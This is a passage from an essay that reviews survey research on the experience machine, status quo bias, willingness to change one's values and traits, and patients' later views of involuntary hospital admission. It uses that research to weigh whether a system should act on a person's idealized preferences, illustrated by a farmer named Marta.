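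Status quo bias could still play a part, because choosing for a stranger might reduce it too. The reader may find it easier to recommend giving up Boris's present life because it isn't her own, but she also knows nothing about the people and places he loves. Similarly, Marta might advise a stranger to sell his farm more readily than she would sell her own, either because she was less biased or because she didn't know what he would be losing.

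### How many people follow the starting point

Results from entering and leaving the machine can be combined to estimate how many people would stay wherever they began. Suppose that 84% of people would refuse to enter, as in Weijers's survey, and that 41% would leave, as in De Brigard's version that stressed how different real life would be. Suppose also that nobody is contrary, meaning that nobody would both enter the machine from outside and leave it from inside. Everyone then belongs to one of three groups, and their shares follow in three steps:

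1. Only people who want reality either way would leave the machine, so they make up 41%.
2. Only people who want the machine either way would enter it, so they make up 100 − 84 = 16%.
3. The remaining 100 − 41 − 16 = 43% would stay outside if they began outside and inside if they began inside.

On these figures, about half of the people who refuse to enter (43 of every 84) do so only because they start outside, while the rest would choose reality from either starting point.

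The 43% is a minimum because it assumes that nobody is contrary, meaning that nobody would move whatever their starting point. If 5% of people loved novelty so much that they would always move, both the 16% who enter the machine and the 41% who leave it would include that 5%. That would leave 11% who want the machine either way and 36% who want reality either way, so the share who follow the starting point would rise to 48%. At the extreme, all 16% who enter could be contrary, and 59% would follow the starting point.

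The choice of reversed story makes a larger difference. The table keeps the 84% fixed and uses each of De Brigard's results in turn, again assuming that nobody is contrary.

| Reversed story | Want reality either way | Want the machine either way | Follow the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 13% | 16% | 71% |
| Real life completely different | 41% | 16% | 43% |
| Wealth in Monaco | 50% | 16% | 34% |
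| No information | 54% | 16% | 30% |

Fewer than a third of people stay where they are in the version that gave no information, although the prison story alone would suggest that most do.

These calculations are only illustrations, because the 84% and the other figures come from different people. Weijers surveyed students in New Zealand, while De Brigard surveyed American students at least two years earlier. The groups were also small. If the 41% came from about two dozen students, as the other results did, the share who follow the starting point could plausibly be as low as 23% or as high as 60%. The stories also offer different amounts of pleasure. Nozick's machine provides any experience the user wants, but De Brigard's students were asked to imagine that they had been living ordinary lives in theirs, and most of his versions did not promise anything better if they stayed. Some students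 might enter a machine for extraordinary pleasures but see no reason to stay in one for an ordinary life.

A better experiment would give both stories to the same people, although they might notice the reversal and try to be consistent. Löhr's 2018 study, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, compared people's answers across several versions of the machine to see whether philosophers, who have practice in setting aside irrelevant details, would be more consistent than other people. They were only slightly more consistent. Philosophical training therefore seems to do little to stop people's answers changing from one version to another, and it may bring biases of its own. Textbooks have long presented the machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism, so a philosopher may refuse it partly because she learned that this was the right answer.

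### Answers that ignore the story

Some people refuse the machine for reasons the story has already excluded, such as a worry that it will break down when they have read that it works perfectly. Weijers found such reasons among 34% of the students who rejected Nozick's machine. He classed another 10% as having imagined too much, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. Löhr found one or the other of these problems in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

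It is tempting to dismiss the preference for reality on these grounds. But Weijers's results suggest that most people would refuse even without such answers. Of the 66 students who chose reality, about 29 gave a reason of one kind or the other. If we discard all 29 and keep every answer in favour of the machine, 37 of the remaining 50 students, or 74%, still choose reality. (This treats the two kinds of answer as separate. If some students gave both, more than 37 would remain.)

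Some of the discarded answers may also be sensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to counting "unnatural" as a failure of imagination, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it. One philosopher in Löhr's study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The researcher had asked about her own good. Her reply answers that question if she meant that a life without them would be worse for her, but not if she meant that she had a moral duty to them.

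### Attachment to particular people

In 2011 Basil Smith proposed that De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine because leaving would mean losing particular things they valued, above all their relationships. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) re-examines De Brigard's versions in light of this proposal. A student who leaves the machine for Monaco gains money but loses everyone she knows. The version that stresses how different real life would be makes that loss explicit, whereas the version that gives no information lets her imagine returning to much the same people. Attachment would therefore produce the same pattern of answers as status quo bias, but it need not be irrational. For example, a person who turns down a better-paid job abroad because her children live nearby is not making a mistake.

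Smith ran his own experiments with participants from two countries and a wider range of backgrounds. In one version, participants would have to start a new life in reality and form new relationships. Weijers reports a result of 71% for this version, compared with the 59% who stayed in De Brigard's comparable one, and thinks the stronger emphasis on starting again explains most of the difference. In another version, reality contained exact replacements for the people and surroundings in the machine. Weijers accepts that Smith's results may greatly reduce the apparent status quo bias in De Brigard's figures, but argues that a significant effect would remain.

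In 2018 Weijers tested the importance of relationships directly. He told 140 American workers from an online platform that they could permanently enter a machine where life would be much more enjoyable and varied, and free of illness. They would meet no real people there but would experience the company of improved versions of their favourite people. He asked them to choose what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on their family and friends, and 42% chose the machine. Another 101 workers read a version in which all their family and friends had already decided to enter machines of their own, so the workers would lose contact with them whatever they chose. In this version 68% chose the machine.

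The share who preferred reality fell from 58% to 32%, although everyone still began in reality. Assuming nobody would enter the machine only if their family stayed behind, these results suggest that 42% would enter in either case, 32% would refuse in either case, and 26% would refuse only if their family stayed behind. This last group seems to value reality mainly because the people they love are in it.

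Attachment explains this result well, but other explanations are possible. Once everyone a person knows has entered the machine, neither option preserves her old life, so even someone with a strong status quo bias would have less reason to stay. If she trusts the judgement of her family and friends, she may also reasonably take their decisions as evidence in the machine's favour. To separate attachment from a general dislike of change, researchers would need a story in which a person keeps her companions and nearly everything else changes.

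If the explanation from attachment is right, people who described their relationships as supportive and rewarding should have been especially reluctant to enter the machine and leave the others behind. In Weijers's survey, they were more willing to enter, after he took their other answers about their lives into account. Weijers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so this result may be due to chance. Alternatively, people with good relationships may have been particularly attracted by the promise of experiencing improved versions of them.

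That possibility raises the question of whether people are attached to their companions or to the experience of having them. Someone who refuses to enter Nozick's machine for her brother's sake stays with a real brother, while someone who refuses to leave De Brigard's for the same reason stays with a simulation, and knows it, at least until the official erases her memory. The second refusal is harder to defend as loyalty to a person, because there may be no person to be loyal to, but she might still value the life in which he appeared. Weijers suggests that whether such a preference counts as a bias may depend on whether a relationship has to continue in reality or only in experience. He guesses that the last human being on Earth would rather enter a machine that simulated her old friends than remain alone among familiar places, but he offers this as a thought experiment and has no survey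 results to support it.

### A pill instead of a machine

If people refused the machine simply because it would change their lives, they should refuse other large changes about as often. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasurable experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The starting point was the same in both scenarios, so the 24-point difference has to come from what the options involve.

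A pill is more familiar than a tank and electrodes, which may account for part of the difference. It also leaves the user's contact with the world intact. She still sees her real friends and does her real job, but feels better. She might worry that her feelings no longer suit her circumstances, as when a person feels cheerful at a funeral, but she would not be living among illusions. The encyclopedia therefore considers the pill a separate thought experiment and warns against comparing it with the machine. This is a good reason not to treat the 53% as a corrected measure of how many people are hedonists. But the comparison is still useful as a test of a general reluctance to change, which might explain why 47% refused the pill but cannot by itself explain why so many more people refused the machine.

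### Two equally pleasant lives

Rowland objected to the story of Boris's divided life because the machine offers him far more pleasure than reality does. A participant may think that reality has value in itself and still recommend the machine, just as someone who values honesty may lie to save a life. The 55% who chose the machine for Boris therefore aren't necessarily hedonists.

Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in reality or in the machine. Boris had spent half his life in each place and had half of his most enjoyable experiences there. Both options would be new lives, and he would die if he chose neither. Of 81 people from an online platform, 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Status quo bias is a poor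 explanation of this result, since neither option would continue Boris's existing life.

However, participants could not answer that the two lives would be equally good, which is what a hedonist ought to believe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Most explanations mentioned the value of reality itself. Rowland also expects indifferent participants to have split about evenly between the two options. If they did, the eight answers for the machine imply that at most about 16 of the 81 participants were indifferent.

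The explanations are good evidence, but the assumption about indifferent people is doubtful. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, criticise a similar comparison between identical lives because one life contains a "freebie", an apparent good that requires no sacrifice. A participant who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters may as well choose reality in case she is wrong, because Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing it. People like her would all give the same answer. Rowland's result therefore supports the claim that most people give reality some value, but that value could be very small.

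We can tell how much people value reality only when they have to give something up for it. In Weijers's story, Boris would lose most of his pleasure by choosing reality, and about 45% of the students still recommended it to him. In the 2018 survey, 32% preferred reality even though the machine was much more enjoyable and everyone they loved had gone. Some of these people may have doubted that the machine would work, and those in the 2018 survey may have had some bias towards the life they were already living. But Boris's life was divided, so the students had no existing state to favour, and status quo bias does not easily explain why nearly half of them chose reality for him despite the lost pleasure.

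## Whether the machine results carry over to changing one's own values

In the machine experiments, people's starting point, their attachment to particular people and the value they place on reality all seem to influence whether they accept a large change. These factors may not explain why someone refuses idealization, because idealization changes different things than the machine does and leaves the person in a different situation.

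### Comparing the two offers

The clearest difference is that Nozick's machine gives its user false beliefs, while an idealized self has more true beliefs than the present self. Someone who refuses the machine because she would rather know how things are therefore has a reason to accept idealization. Many people say they care about truth. In five studies reported in *When Thinking About Themselves and God, People Believe Truth Matters More than Control*, Nakkawita, Solomon and Higgins compared the wish to establish what is real and right with the wish to manage what happens in one's life. Participants tended to rate truth as more important.

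But it matters who learns the truth. When a system idealizes Marta, it adds facts about distant poverty and the farm's prospects to its model of her, but Marta herself learns nothing. If the system then sells the farm, she has to live with a decision whose reasons she may not understand and, under Yudkowsky's proposal, might never hear. If she values truth, she should want the system to teach her what the idealized Marta would know, but she has much less reason to want it to act on conclusions she hasn't reached herself. Nakkawita and colleagues' participants ranked truth above control, but nobody asked them to give up control so that a system could act on truths they hadn't learned.

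The user of Nozick's machine chooses experiences she already wants, so she can judge the offer by her present wants. Marta, for example, can ask herself whether she wants a thriving farm or only the impression of one. She can't judge idealization so easily, because it would change her wants, and she and the idealized Marta would disagree about whether losing the farm was a loss.

In the same 1974 discussion, Nozick also imagined a transformation machine that would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine that would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He thought something would still be wrong, and suggested that people want to live their own lives, which no machine can do for them. A system that works out what an idealized Marta would want and then sells the farm acts much like the result machine, so Nozick's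 complaint applies to it quite directly. De Brigard and Weijers asked about the experience machine, so their results don't show how people would respond to the other two.

Finally, a person has to live in the experience machine to get anything from it, but a system can consult an idealized version of her without changing her. Marta could treat the result as advice, let the system act on it, or undergo a change that gave her the idealized values. The table compares these three options with the machine.

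| | What changes | Who has truer beliefs | How Marta lives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Her experiences | Nobody | Deceived, with her old wants |
| Consulting her idealized self | The advice she receives | The model, and Marta if she listens | As before, free to ignore the advice |
| Acting on her idealized self's wishes | Her circumstances | The model | In new circumstances, with her old wants |
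| Changing Marta herself | Her beliefs and wants | Marta | With new wants |

The machine results carry over best to changing Marta herself, since she too would trade one whole way of life for another. They have little bearing on consultation, which wouldn't separate her from her friends or commit her to anything. If the system targets her idealized values, attachment matters as much as it did for the machine, because selling the farm would take it from Marta just as leaving De Brigard's machine would have taken away his students' companions. A preference for reality over illusion matters much less, because she lives in the real world whether or not the system sells the farm.

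### A reversed question about values

To reverse the starting point for idealization, we need a story in which a person's present values are already the idealized ones. The example below is invented, and any claims about how people would answer it are guesses.

Marta learns from old medical records that at twenty-five she had no interest in the farm and wanted to sell it to pay for travel. She had then agreed to a treatment that gave her the equivalent of many years of study and reflection. It left her caring about the land and the family that had worked it, and she later forgot the treatment. The clinic now offers to restore her old desires. She would keep everything she knows and be about equally happy either way. Does she want her old desires back?

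We can compare her answer with the one she gives to the usual question, in which her present values developed naturally and the clinic offers to replace them with idealized ones.

| Would she accept idealized values now? | Would she want her old values back? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | She keeps whichever values she has, from bias, loyalty or because she judges by them |
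| No | Yes | She prefers values that nobody has idealized, wherever she starts |
| Yes | No | She prefers idealized values, wherever she starts |
| Yes | Yes | She likes change, or is dissatisfied with herself in both stories |

If Marta answers no to both questions, she may look like a case of status quo bias, which was De Brigard's diagnosis for the machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people would refuse idealized values and 75% would keep them if they already had them. Then at least 55% would keep whichever values they started with, by the same arithmetic as for De Brigard's results. For the machine, that would be good evidence that the starting point influences many people's choices.

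The same pattern would be much weaker evidence of bias about values, because people use their values to make the choice. An honest shopkeeper would refuse a pill that made her enjoy cheating her customers, and one who already enjoyed cheating might refuse the opposite pill. Both could refuse without favoring the existing state as such. De Brigard could change the starting point while his students' values stayed the same, but in Marta's story both change together.

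Her answers could still be informative. If she would keep her love of the farm after learning where it came from, she can't consistently say that values produced by idealization could never be her own. She could still object to losing the particular values she has, or think the clinic was lucky the first time. If she asked for her old wants back, status quo bias could not explain her refusal. But that would be a strange answer, since she would be choosing to bring back wants that no longer appeal to her.

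An experimenter could separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the values themselves by hiding what the values are. Participants could advise a stranger on whether to live by his values from before an idealization or those from after it, without learning what either set contains. Half would read that he currently has the earlier set, and half that he has the later one. If participants usually recommended whichever set he currently had, they could not be doing so because they shared those values. They might still think that changing his values would burden him, so the story would have to make clear that it wouldn't.

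The condition that Marta keeps her knowledge also matters. If the clinic could restore her old wants only by making her ignorant again, she might refuse out of love of truth. If the old wants would fade as soon as she thought about what she now knows, that would suggest they had depended on ignorance.

### Surveys on changing oneself

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking people directly whether an idealized version of themselves should speak for them. The nearest studies ask people which of their traits they would like to change.

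Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental abilities. In one study, participants rated how important each of 19 traits was to a person's identity and said whether they would be willing to enhance it. They rated empathy and kindness as the most important. Only 13% were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the lowest figures for any of the traits, as Carter (2015) reports in *Putting a Price on Empathy*. People were much more willing to improve traits that seemed less central to who they were, such as concentration.

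A general dislike of change would not produce this pattern, since a drug for concentration changes the existing state just as a drug for kindness does. The bias might be stronger for traits that people value more, but a simpler explanation is that people may refuse a kindness pill because they think it would turn them into someone else. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe earlier experiments in which adults imagined changes in another person's traits. Participants thought that a change in moral traits would alter the person most, more than a change in personality traits such as shyness would. People who refuse the pill for this reason would still have to explain why becoming someone else is bad, since few people would complain if a selfish uncle became generous.

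This reluctance differs from moral disapproval. How morally acceptable participants found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. Similarly, Marta could refuse to let a system act for her idealized self but be happy for her neighbours to agree to it.

Riis and colleagues also found that an advertising slogan could remove the effect. When they presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in improving a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to improve less fundamental ones. If the drug was the same, a preference that changes with the slogan looks like a mistake, but participants may have learned from the slogan that the drug would bring out a disposition they already had.

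Idealization is ambiguous in the same way. "What you would want if you were closer to the person you wish you were" sounds like enabling, while "what a computer's improved model of you would want" sounds like replacement. A survey could probably get a favorable or unfavorable result by using only one of these descriptions. Carter doubts that the slogan would work for moral traits. The slogan study tested ease in meeting new people, which participants considered less central to identity than kindness and were already far more willing to enhance.

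The drugs may have put people off. Hannikainen, Hudson and colleagues (2020) followed people for 15 weeks and found that most wanted to become more empathic, especially by getting better at seeing other people's points of view. The two groups may have differed, but people can also want more empathy without wanting to get it from a pill. If Marta is like this, she might hope to become more generous over the years and still refuse to let a system treat her as though she already had.

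The economist Robin Hanson, in *Improved Cores Unwanted*, suspects that beliefs follow the same pattern as traits, so that the more important a belief is to someone's identity, the less she wants to improve it through evidence or analysis. This is a guess, since Riis and colleagues asked about traits, not beliefs. If he is right, some people who refuse idealization are making a mistake by their own standards, at least if they want their beliefs to be true. Refusing to improve a trait is harder to call a mistake. A reader of Hanson's post replied that he was well below average in kindness and empathy and had no desire for more of either.

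### Whether people want to be better

The idealized Marta gives most of the farm's proceeds to strangers, so she is more generous than Marta is now. People don't often seem to want this kind of change. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew these participants well how they wanted the participants to change. Both groups wanted changes in moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, less than changes in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

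The difference was large when participants named their three most important changes. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities, moral character is not a priority*, reports that in one group 48% included becoming less anxious and 44% becoming less depressed, while only 9% included becoming more compassionate and 3% becoming more moral in general. This need not contradict Hannikainen and colleagues, because a person can want more empathy and still want several other changes more.

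Sun and Goodwin found the same difference after they took people's current traits into account, which counts against the explanation that participants already considered themselves good enough. People generally wanted to change most where they rated themselves worst, but this was less true of moral traits. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* summarises similar findings from earlier research. People who rated themselves low on honesty and humility were no more likely than others to want more of them, and people higher in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, tended to have a stronger wish to be manipulative.

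This helps the defender of idealization in one way, because if people who lack honesty seldom notice or mind, their present wishes are a poor guide to how much correction they need. But Yudkowsky's definition relies on those wishes, since it extrapolates people towards who they wish they were. For many of these participants, that person would be calmer and happier but not noticeably more moral. A less anxious Marta might worry less about the farm's debts and be even more determined to keep the farm. The system would have to rely on her learning more or thinking longer, rather than on her wish to be different, to arrive at a Marta who gives the money away.

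### Values that would change anyway

Marta may think her refusal protects values that would otherwise last, but there is evidence that people overestimate how long their values will last. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a popular television show and asked them to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later. The researchers compared the changes that people of one age predicted with the changes that people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, since both concerned the decade from 30 to 40.

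People predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but still present among those over 50. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had relied on participants' memories of their past selves instead of data on how people actually change. The same gap would appear if people predicted accurately but exaggerated how much they had already changed.

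Quoidbach and colleagues checked how accurately people remember their past personalities. They used another survey in which 3,808 adults had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when nothing changes, the two tests scored 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, present and remembered personality scored 0.51, and present and predicted personality scored 0.65. People therefore remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little, although the comparison is approximate because the two samples took different tests. The researchers made no such check for values, and people may remember their old values less accurately than their old personalities.

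Predicting no change can also be reasonable. If Marta expects her values to shift but doesn't know in which direction, her best guess for each value may be its present level. To test this explanation, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. People again expected less change than others remembered, so uncertainty about the direction can't be the whole explanation.

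Marta would therefore be unwise to assume that her values will stay the same if she refuses. She may care less about the farm in ten years even without an AI's help. Ordering the system never to sell it, whatever she says later, would be a more serious mistake. Quoidbach and colleagues found a smaller version of this mistake among 170 people. On average, participants said they would pay $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform in the coming week.

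Her values will change, but that gives her no reason to prefer the changes that a system predicts from reflection. Her values ordinarily change through events in her own life, such as illness, friendships and bad harvests, and by the time she acts on the new values they are hers. If the system acts today on what she might value in ten years, it acts for someone who doesn't exist yet and may never. The study supports keeping decisions reversible more than it supports idealization.

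### Where people look for their true preferences

Defenders of idealization sometimes describe its result as what a person really wants. Whether people accept that description depends partly on where they think real wants come from. *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, a paper for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults on whether careful thought or gut feeling reveals someone's authentic preference.

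The paper's *Supplemental Online Materials* report a simple version of the question, in which 200 people imagined themselves or someone else facing a moral decision, such as whether to steal. Asked what best reveals a person's true preference, 56% chose gut instinct, 30% careful thought and 11.5% whatever is good or right. An idealized self is partly a product of careful thought, so many of these people might doubt that its wishes are more truly theirs than their current ones. Marta could agree that the idealized Marta reasons better and still think that she herself is more authentic.

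The preference for gut feeling is weaker than those percentages suggest. In the main experiment, about 1,200 people read about someone whose head and gut disagreed over an action. They were slightly more likely to think the person truly wanted to do it when the gut favoured it (an average of 3.44, against 3.18 when the head did, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference). Whether the action was wrong made far more difference. Neutral actions, such as buying a sandwich, averaged 3.98, while wrong ones, such as stealing it, averaged 2.63.

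When the action was wrong, the mental process participants trusted also depended on which one favoured the action. The researchers estimated that when gut feeling favoured doing wrong, 51% of people thought careful thought revealed the true preference and 15% thought gut feeling did. When careful thought favoured doing wrong, 46% trusted gut feeling and 15% trusted careful thought. So although few people chose goodness as the sign of a true preference when asked in general, many seem to have chosen whichever process agreed with their own morality.

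Participants' politics had a similar effect. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to think a stranger's true preferences on issues like abortion and gun control were the Democratic ones. In another experiment, participants judged a person's true view on abortion to be closer to their own if they had read that the person was good deep down.

This gives Marta a specific reason for distrust. Someone who thinks money should go to the poor will tend to see the generous Marta as the real one, while the farmer next door may think the real Marta is the one who is loyal to the land. Each could mistake a moral opinion for a fact about her. The designers of an idealizing system probably have the same tendency, and so does Marta, who may call her attachment to the farm her true self because she approves of it.

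The wish to be different may also have less authority than it seems to. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Joshua Knobe (2024) discusses Sandra, who craves heroin but wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe rejects the idea that wishes about one's own desires are what matters, though Sandra's wish to be without the craving is a natural explanation. If he is right, people may not accept an idealized self as truly theirs even if it fits the person they wish they were.

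People also want different kinds of thinking for different decisions. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* describes research in which Americans thought deliberation suited problems with several steps or an objective answer better, and intuition suited matters of taste better. Oktar and Lombrozo's five experiments in *Deciding to be authentic* support the idea that people recommend intuition when authenticity matters. Marta might therefore welcome an idealized self's advice on which loan to repay first but refuse its advice on whether to keep her family's farm. People outside the United States may divide these decisions differently.

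### Changes nobody can assess beforehand

Opponents of Marta's refusal can still say that she doesn't know what she is missing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some changes, such as having a first child or becoming a vampire, nobody can know this in advance. A person can learn what such a change is like only by going through it, and it may also alter her deepest preferences.

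Paul argues against a familiar picture of rational choice, in which a person imagines what each option would be like for her, gives it a value and picks the best one. Before the change, she can't give the new life a value because she doesn't know what living it would be like. And if the change will alter her preferences, it is unclear whether she should compare the options using her present preferences or her later ones, even if she knows exactly what the new life would be like.

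If idealization would transform Marta in this way, the charge of ignorance is much weaker. We can fairly criticise her for refusing a two-minute summary of the farm's finances, but not for lacking knowledge that only the change could give her. But this doesn't favour refusing over accepting, since she would be choosing just as ignorantly if she said yes.

Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life and preferences would be like. On this view, Marta could reasonably accept if she was curious or decline if she was happy as she was, and neither choice would be a mistake about the facts.

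One objection is that ignorance is only a form of uncertainty, and people decide under uncertainty all the time. Marta has already been through changes she could not imagine beforehand, such as growing up, and can estimate from them how she tends to cope. She might give another such change a 70% chance of leaving her glad and a 30% chance of leaving her sorry, and decide on that basis. Her estimate would be rough, because earlier changes may be poor guides to a much larger one. The estimate also would not settle which preferences should count.

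Paul's argument applies most directly to changing Marta herself. If the system only acts on a model, Marta doesn't go through the transformation, and she can learn in advance what the farm would sell for, who would get the money and where she would live. She may not know what life without the farm would feel like, but that is an ordinary uncertainty of moving house in old age rather than uncertainty about what having an unfamiliar mind would be like.

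If some knowledge comes only from experience, the model also has a problem, because it has to represent what fifty more years of reflection would be like for Marta in order to predict what she would want after them. If it can't, the idealized Marta is partly ignorant too. If it can, the idealized Marta may know something important that Marta doesn't, but Marta can't currently check it.

Some refusals don't depend on knowing what life as one's idealized self would be like. If Marta promised her father that she would keep the land, she can refuse to sell it because of that promise.

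## What people say after a change they resisted

If reluctance to change is often a mistake, people who change despite it should tend to approve of the change afterwards (later endorsement). Nobody has been idealized, so the evidence has to come from other changes. Researchers have followed people who left jobs or partners after long hesitation, and psychiatric patients whom doctors treated against their will.

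### Letting a coin decide

In January 2013 the economist Steven Levitt opened a website for people who could not make up their minds. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes how visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit a job, said how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant they should make the change, and tails meant they should leave things alone for at least two months. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. He surveyed the visitors two and six months after they tossed the coin, along with a friend or relative if they had named one.

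Six months after an important decision, people who had made the change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than people who had not. But they might have been happier anyway, for example if people tend to change jobs when they have good prospects. Comparing people who got heads with people who got tails avoids this problem, because the coin toss was random and the two groups should have had equally good prospects on average.

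After two months, 63% of people had done what the coin advised, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had ignored it. For decisions that independent raters considered important, the figure was 56%. At two months, only half of the people told to change had changed, while three quarters of those told to stay put had stayed put. By six months, about 60% of both groups had followed the coin, so some of the early reluctance to change was only delay.

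For the important decisions, heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed by six months. Levitt estimated what the change did for them by dividing one difference by another:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The result was 2.15 points, with a standard error of 0.65, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from 0.9 to 3.4 points. The heads group was on average only about a quarter of a point happier than the tails group (2.15 × 0.112 ≈ 0.24). If the coin affected happiness only by causing changes, that difference came entirely from the 11 people in every hundred whom it moved to change, and they must have gained about two points on average. Minor decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, had no clear effect on happiness.

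The estimate is sensitive to that condition. If being told to change raised everyone's happiness by 0.05 points, whether or not they acted, dividing by 0.112 would add an extra 0.45 points to the estimate. The gains also differ between decisions. Only quitting a job and ending a relationship had a statistically significant effect of their own after six months, and the estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points, is too large to take literally. The estimate for going back to school was almost exactly zero, and the one for having a child was slightly negative, though both were very imprecise. People who consider leaving a job or a relationship are often already unhappy in it, whereas Marta is not unhappy with her farm.

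Levitt's participants were also unusual. He recruited them largely through his own podcast and blog, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were willing to let a coin toss influence their life decisions, and some may have been unusually bad at deciding for themselves.

The six-month result for important decisions uses 2,874 replies from 8,026 coin tosses. Some replies are missing because the study ended before everyone was due for a second survey, but other people didn't answer. Levitt used the friends' reports to find out who was missing. Among people whose friends considered them happier than average at six months, 82% of those who had changed sent in a survey, compared with 69% of those who had not. Happy people who had changed are therefore probably over-represented, and Levitt calculates that this exaggerates the simple comparison between changers and non-changers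 by about 20%. It would distort the coin-based estimate only if happy people replied more readily after heads than after tails, and he found no sign of that. But he could not check people whose friends hadn't replied either, and 70% of participants had named no friend.

In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt offered a rule of thumb that people who cannot decide should choose the change. The rule does not apply to Marta, because she has decided. His website told visitors who rated a change as very likely or very unlikely that they seemed to have made up their minds, though they could still toss the coin. He also notes that divorce might be devastating for a contented couple and still be right for a couple on the brink. He wanted to measure the effect of a change on people who were on the brink of making it.

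### The thank-you theory

The psychiatric evidence concerns people who did say no. In many countries, doctors can keep someone with a severe mental illness in hospital against her will. *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process* describes one justification, that the patient may be violent, and an older one, that she needs treatment. Her later opinion of being kept there seems highly relevant if the aim is to help her, but it hardly matters if the aim is to protect other people.

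The psychiatrist Alan Stone called a justification of this second kind the "thank-you theory". It holds that a patient refuses treatment because her illness prevents her from recognising that she needs it. Once the treatment has worked, she will recognise the need and may be grateful that the doctors overruled her. The doctors can therefore act now on the approval they expect later. A defender of idealization could similarly argue that Marta would thank the system for selling the farm if she understood what it understood.

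In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999) tested the theory's prediction at two American hospitals. They interviewed 433 psychiatric patients within two days of admission and 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of the patients interviewed twice, 64 had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, and 33 of these (52%) later said that they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 patients who had at first accepted the need later denied it. If patients had been answering carelessly, about as many should have changed their answers in each direction, so the shift towards approval is probably real.

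The figure of 52% overstates the support for the theory, however, because 41% of all the patients who denied needing hospital at admission had entered voluntarily, and voluntary patients were more likely to change their minds. Among those whom doctors had committed against their will, 61% still believed at follow-up that they had not needed hospital. Patients who had felt coerced changed their minds less often (20 of 45) than those who had not (13 of 18). Of the 23 patients with the firmest objection, who denied both that they needed hospital and that they were mentally ill, eight came to accept the need.

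Gratitude was even less common. Patients who had felt coerced at admission continued to feel that they had been, and they came to feel no better about the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being glad that something happened from being grateful to someone for doing it. If a thief delays a traveller and she misses a train that later crashes, she may be glad she missed it without being grateful to the thief. Patients can be glad of the treatment and still resent the people who imposed it. In a South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of involuntary patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been admitted.

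The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, gives later approval a more modest role. He holds that it does not cancel the earlier refusal and that the patient was still coerced. But if enough patients approve in retrospect, he counts this as evidence that the doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. This seems the most defensible version of the theory, though it does not specify how many patients are enough.

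### How many approve, and how many never do

The largest study of the question is Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues' *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010). Researchers in 11 European countries interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients within a week of admission, then interviewed 1,809 of them again after one month and 1,613 after three. They asked patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how right or wrong they now thought their admission was.

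| Rating of the admission | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (entirely wrong) | 17% | 13% |
| 1 to 4 | 15% | 14% |
| 5 (neutral) | 12% | 11% |
| 6 to 9 | 34% | 39% |
| 10 (entirely right) | 22% | 24% |

The share of patients giving a rating above 5 rose from 55% to 63%. After three months, more than a quarter still thought the admission more wrong than right, and about one in eight thought it entirely wrong. These figures exclude patients who could not be interviewed again. Among everyone interviewed at the start, the share approving at three months would be 44% if none of the missing patients approved and 74% if all of them did. Roughly half of the eligible patients never took part.

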